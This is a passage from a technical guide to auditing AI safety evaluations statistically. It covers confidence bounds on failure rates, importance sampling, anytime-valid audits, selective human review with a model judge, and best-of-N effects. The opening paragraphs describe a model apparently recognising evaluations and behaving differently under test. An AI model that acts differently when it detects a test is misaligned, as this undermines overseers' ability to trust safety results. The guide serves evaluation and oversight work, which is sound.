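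The team can test this by rewriting some marked prompts to look like ordinary use, with realistic details and no telltale wording, and comparing the failure rates. If the rewritten prompts caused failures 5% of the time, 59 of them would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The team should first check the rewritten prompts with questions like those in *EvalDetectBench*. If the system can still distinguish them from real ones, a second clean result would prove little.

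Sometimes an evaluator should make no claim. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a middle course, an audit procedure that produces a claim limited to the test conditions.

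### Wording the result

"The system is safe on high-risk requests" claims too much, because the sample allows a failure rate of about 1% and covers only test prompts. "Testing can never show that a system is safe" claims too little, because 300 clean records are strong evidence against a failure rate of 2% or more on prompts like these. Lázaro and colleagues ask for survey conclusions that state the design prevalence, the confidence achieved and the assumptions about the method's sensitivity. The safety team could follow the same practice:

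- **For future runs:** "Reviewers found no failures in 300 randomly chosen high-risk records. If they recognise 80% of failures, as a test with 20 planted failures suggests, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.3% of similar runs would fail. This assumes that the runs are independent."
- **For the existing records:** "On the same assumption about reviewers, at most five of the 600 high-risk records in this evaluation contain a failure, with 95% confidence."
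- **For single cells:** "We read 25 high-risk records in each cell. This rules out very frequent failures, but in any one cell up to 14% of similar runs could fail."
- **For the unmarked records:** "We found no failures in 360 randomly chosen controls. About 118 of the 11,400 unmarked records could still contain one. We did not use the high-risk result to lower this figure, because we have no current estimate of how well the risk rule works."
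- **For use outside the test:** "We have not checked whether the system recognises these prompts as tests, so these limits apply only to its behaviour under test conditions."

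## Searching for rare failures while keeping a valid estimate

A random sample of 360 controls has a 70% chance of missing a failure that occurs in one record in a thousand. If a failure is too rare for a clean sample of feasible size to rule out, reading more random records will not settle whether it occurs. Reviewers find more failures if they follow up whatever looks suspicious, but this changes which records they read and can distort the estimated failure rate.

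### How following up distorts the result

Suppose every control stratum has a failure rate of 2%. The team reads 30 controls in each of the 12 cells, and wherever it finds a failure, it reads another 60. The combined records from the cells it followed up would show a failure rate of 2.8% on average, because the team chose those cells for their high first results. The other cells would show 0%, and nobody would read more of their records to correct that. The average over all 12 cells would be about 1.3%, below the true 2%, even if the team gave each cell its proper weight. The first 30 records from each cell, taken alone, would still give an unbiased estimate.

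A team can also raise its chance of a false claim by stopping when the results look favorable. Suppose it wants to claim that a failure rate is below 1% and runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after every record. It could make the claim after 299 records with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a false claim is 5% at the first of these points, 7.6% by the second and 9.3% by the third. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who could keep checking such a test forever would be certain to get the desired result eventually.

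### Sampling likely failures more often

*Importance sampling* lets a team concentrate on inputs that are likely to cause failures and still estimate the overall rate. The team draws those inputs more often than they occur in the *target distribution*, the mix of inputs it wants to draw conclusions about. It then multiplies each result by a weight:

weight = probability of the input under the target distribution / probability of the input under the sampling distribution

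The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by the number of runs. Design weights serve the same purpose for stored records, but importance sampling also works for inputs that a program generates as it runs.

Suppose that 90% of the requests an assistant receives are plain, 8% involve role-play and 2% are in a language it handles poorly. The team makes 1,000 test runs and gives the last two kinds half of them:

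| Kind of request | Target share | Runs | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 500 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Role-play | 8% | 400 | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Other language | 2% | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000 | | 41 | 9.8 |

The raw failure rate is 4.1%, but the weighted estimate is 0.98%, with a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. The standard error would be 0.31 points for 1,000 runs drawn in the target proportions, so the team would need about 2,000 such runs to match the weighted estimate's precision.

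Now suppose the team doesn't think of the other language and divides its runs equally between plain and role-play requests. At the same failure rates, it would find one plain failure with a weight of 1.8 and 25 role-play failures with a weight of 0.16, giving an estimate of 0.58%. This estimate omits failures in the other language, which make up about 40% of the total, and more runs would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. The method is unbiased only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

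As a precaution, teams commonly draw a fixed share of runs from the target distribution itself. If that share is 10%, no weight can exceed 10. But in this example only about two of the 1,000 runs would use the other language, and the team would have a two-thirds chance of seeing no failure in that language. The precaution makes the estimate correct on average, but a single audit could still miss the problem.

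### Learning where to sample

A team may not know in advance which inputs cause failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a program learn this from early results. Five-nines reliability means being right 99.999% of the time. Estimating the corresponding failure rate of 0.001% with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about ten million ordinary runs.

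They tested three small models on school mathematics, not safety. Each of nine templates was a word problem with blanks for names and numbers, and filling the blanks gave about 100,000 problems per template. A model failed a problem if the majority of its answers, over 4 to 24 attempts, was wrong. The program then learned where to sample, using the *cross-entropy method*:

1. It gives every value of every blank an equal chance and draws a batch of problems.
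2. It keeps the problems that the model failed and weights them to allow for how it drew them.
3. It moves the probabilities for each blank a tenth of the way towards the values that appear in those failures.
4. After ten rounds, it mixes in the original distribution and estimates the failure rate by importance sampling.

This works if failures follow a pattern, and many did. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. The largest reduction in runs was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on another template, where the method needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow interval. In most cases the method cut the number of runs by more than half, but it made almost no difference on a template where the same Gemini model failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were more spread out.

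A safety team should expect smaller savings than the 156-fold headline figure, which came from majority votes over 16 attempts. Such votes remove most chance errors and leave the systematic ones. With votes over four attempts, the saving on the same template was about 6%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well on single answers, which are what users usually receive. They also reported the best results from many settings, keeping only settings whose intervals contained the true rate about as often as they should. They could check this because they had already run the models on every problem, which a team facing an unknown failure rate cannot do.

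The program also has to find some failures before it can adjust its sampling. If a model fails on 0.01% of problems, a first batch of 500 has a 95% chance of containing no failures, in which case the sampling distribution stays the same. The researchers left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to estimate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate how likely a given request is to lead to a harmful output. It samples from deliberately unsafe versions of the model, which produce such outputs more often.

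### An audit that can stop at any time

Importance sampling requires the team to know the probability of drawing each input. People who follow their suspicions seldom know this, so they cannot turn their findings into an average failure rate. Zhou and colleagues ask what such an audit can establish instead, and answer with two opposed hypotheses:

- **The model's null hypothesis:** every group that makes up at least a set share of inputs (5% in the experiments) reaches a target score. Rejecting this means that the system has a weak spot.
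- **The auditor's null hypothesis:** within a set budget, the auditor will settle on groups that score below the target. Rejecting this means that the system has passed this particular audit.

At each step, the auditor chooses a group, using anything learned so far, and reads a record drawn at random from it. The evidence accumulates through bets, as in the method for unseen failure types. Suppose that the target is a 90% pass rate, and the auditor bets that the chosen groups pass only 70% of the time. Each record then multiplies the auditor's capital by one of two factors:

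failure: 0.30 / 0.10 = 3

pass: 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78

Four failures in the first nine records would take the capital from 1 to 23. If every group had a true pass rate of 90%, the average factor would be 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1, so no choice of groups would make the capital grow on average. If some groups did better than 90%, the capital would tend to shrink. In either case, as before, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check after every record and reject the model's null hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches 20.

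The auditor has this freedom only in choosing the group, and must then draw records from it at random. Opening a record because it already looks like a failure breaks this rule. The group must also be large enough. In the running example, a whole cell (8.3% of the records) or all 600 marked records (5%) would qualify, but the 50 marked records in one cell (0.4%) would not.

Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can do better than chance before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find the weak spot with the next record. Once the budget is used up, the auditor starts a second account that grows with each pass. If the auditor bets on a 97% pass rate against the 90% target, this account would need 40 passes in a row to reach 20.

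Even then, the result depends on the auditor's skill. The two hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the auditor's strategy is sure to eventually find a weak spot when one exists. In one experiment, the researchers simulated an AI system that was worse at chemistry questions. An automated auditor that learned from each result found the fault more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans. An auditor that was told the fault's location needed only 15 to 25 records. The auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty system, and the researchers warn that readers could mistake such a pass for evidence that the system is robust.

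They also audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, with agreement ranging from 58% to 100% across categories. The auditor could not see the categories, yet it learned to sample more often from those where the system was inaccurate. Neither experiment involved a safety evaluation or a human auditor.

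### Finding a weak spot, then confirming it

A simpler approach is to use one part of the data to find a weak spot and another to confirm it. In the running example, the 30 controls from deployment C's adversarial "should refuse" cell contained four failures, a rate of 13%. Suppose the team reads 60 new controls from that cell and finds three more. The confirmed rate is 5% (95% interval 1.0% to 13.9%), still far above the 0.6% seen in the other 11 cells, so the weak spot is probably real. Adding the original 30 would raise the rate to 7.8%, but part of their high rate may be luck, because the team looked at this cell only after seeing so many failures in those 30.

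Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a discovery that disappeared in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*. They compared three *workflows*, ways of organising an AI agent's steps, on 80 customer-service tasks to find which did best on average and on which kinds of task its advantage weakened. They did not measure safety. They used 40 tasks for discovery and kept the other 40 for confirmation. They kept all runs of the same task in the same half, as a safety audit should do with all responses to the same prompt.

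With Qwen3-8B, a workflow with added planning and checking beat the basic one by 3.75 percentage points on the discovery tasks, but the two tied on the confirmation tasks. The researchers also set a fixed rule describing where the advantage seemed weakest, using only features known before a run, such as the length of the goal. When they resampled the discovery tasks, the search for such a rule kept producing different ones, so they made no claim about where the advantage was weakest.

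A method that never confirms anything would also avoid false claims, so Xu and colleagues ran a positive control in which they planted a weak spot in simulated results and used 200 tasks for confirmation. The search picked the right rule in 92.1% of trials and confirmed it in 70.1% of those, for an overall success rate of 64.6%. When there was no weak spot, it made a false claim in less than 2% of trials.

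The control also shows how little 40 tasks can confirm. When the rule weighted some tasks so heavily that the 40 were equivalent to only about 20 equally weighted tasks, the stricter of the researchers' two tests had a 3.9% chance of confirming a ten-point effect. The zero difference is therefore a reason not to rely on the 3.75 points, but it does not show that the workflows perform equally well. A safety team should calculate how large its confirmation sample needs to be before splitting its records, because with a small sample it will fail to confirm real weak spots as well as false ones.

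### Limiting what escapes review

Some teams care more about catching unsafe responses before they do harm than about measuring the failure rate. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to limit the share of unsafe responses that nobody reviews. A judge scores how likely each response is to be safe. A person reads every response that scores below a threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest.

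The threshold moves as results arrive. Suppose that at most 10% of unsafe responses should escape review, and that people spot-check 5% of the responses that score above the threshold. Each unsafe response found by a spot check represents 20 unsafe responses, 19 of which escaped review, and it raises the threshold by 17 steps. Each unsafe response found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. The two movements cancel when people find 170 unsafe responses below the threshold for each one they find by spot check. In that case, 19 of 190 unsafe responses (170 plus 20) have escaped review, which is 10%.

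The method works even if the judge's scores are poor, though people then have to read more responses. Because every response has a known, non-zero chance of review, the team can also weight the failures it finds to estimate the failure rate.

Gibbs and colleagues tested three versions on two sets of human-labelled responses to harmful requests. GPT-5.4 judged eight times whether each response was a refusal, and the score was the share of "refusal" votes.

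| | SORRY-Bench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 7,040 | 1,361 |
| Unsafe according to people | 30% | 21% |
| Average score of safe responses | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Average score of unsafe responses | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share of unsafe responses that escaped | Close to the target for all three versions | Slightly above the target for two of the three |

The guarantee allows for such overshoots, because it tightens as unsafe responses accumulate. For the basic version, the share that escapes differs from the target by at most:

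(1 / step size + 1 / spot-check rate) / expected number of unsafe responses

With a step size of 0.1 and a spot-check rate of 5%, this would be 1.4 percentage points for SORRY-Bench's roughly 2,100 unsafe responses, but about 10 points for StrongREJECT's 290. The guarantee means little when failures are rare, so the researchers offer a variant that limits unreviewed failures as a share of all responses.

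They also assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the unsafe responses they read, then with a target of 10%, about 28% of all unsafe responses would go undetected: the 10% that nobody read and a fifth of the other 90%.

### When deployment selects the outputs

Random controls describe typical outputs, which may differ from the ones people end up using. Ma and Zhao (2026) show how large this difference can be in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, which studies engineering design rather than safety evaluation. Researchers in chemistry and machine learning often train a *surrogate*, a model that predicts how well a design would do in an expensive experiment, and use it to pick the most promising of many candidates.

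The study counted a prediction as a failure if it was too optimistic by more than a set tolerance. Two surrogates, built by the same recipe for the same task, had failure rates of 0.247 and 0.252 on random candidates. Each was then used repeatedly to select the best of 1,000 candidates. The prediction for the selected candidate was never a failure with the first surrogate but always a failure with the second, because the second surrogate's failures were on the candidates it ranked highest.

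Suppose that a random audit finds a failure rate of *p* and deployment then picks one of *N* independent candidates. The pick can be a failure only if at least one candidate is, so its failure rate could be anywhere up to:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing the candidates that the deployment selects. The auditor repeatedly draws a set of candidates, uses the surrogate to select one, and checks only that one. If about 300 checks find no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that selected candidates fail less than 1% of the time. Ma and Zhao prove that for a random audit to give the same assurance, the number of checks must grow with the number of candidates.

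The same thing could happen with an assistant that drafts 16 answers and uses a scoring model to pick one. If each draft independently had a 2% chance of being harmful, the share of harmful answers that users see could be anywhere from almost zero to 28%, depending on which drafts the scoring model ranks highest. Control records made of single drafts could not narrow this range. A determined user who retries a request 16 times and chooses among the answers would have a 28% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

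### Dividing the budget

A safety team can combine a random sample with a search if it keeps the two separate. The team draws the random sample first, reads all of it regardless of what the search finds, and never swaps or adds records. The search has its own budget, which reviewers can use wherever they expect to find failures.

In the running example, the team has 660 reviews and might set aside 150 for the search. The cost depends on where it takes them from:

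| Plan | Random controls | Random high-risk records | Search | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 360 | 300 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Search replaces high-risk reviews | 360 | 150 | 150 | 0.65 |
| Search replaces controls | 210 | 300 | 150 | 0.84 |

Taking the reviews for the search from the high-risk strata barely affects the overall estimate, but it weakens a clean result in those strata. With 150 clean records, the failure rate in future runs could be as high as 2.0%, compared with 1.0% for 300. A team that mainly wants to make a claim about high-risk requests should find the time for the search elsewhere.

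Reviewers could start the search with the unexpected results in the random sample. They might read more of deployment C's adversarial records, look for other cases where the assistant refuses a request but corrects a harmful draft, and write new prompts likely to cause the same mistake. To estimate a failure rate for any weak spot they find, they need to reserve some of the 150 reviews for a fresh random sample from it.

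Suppose the team takes the 150 reviews for its search from the high-risk strata. In the random sample, reviewers find failures in 45 of the 150 high-risk records and 6 of the 360 controls. After weighting, these represent about 180 and 190 failures, 370 in total. The search finds another 20 among the stored records that nobody had read. The team could report: "We estimate from a random sample that 370 of the 12,000 records contain a failure. We also searched 150 records that we suspected and found 20 more failures, which we did not use in the estimate." The sample and the search together confirm 71 failures, which is a minimum for the evaluation as a whole. Failures from newly written prompts belong in a separate list because those prompts were never among the 12,000 records.
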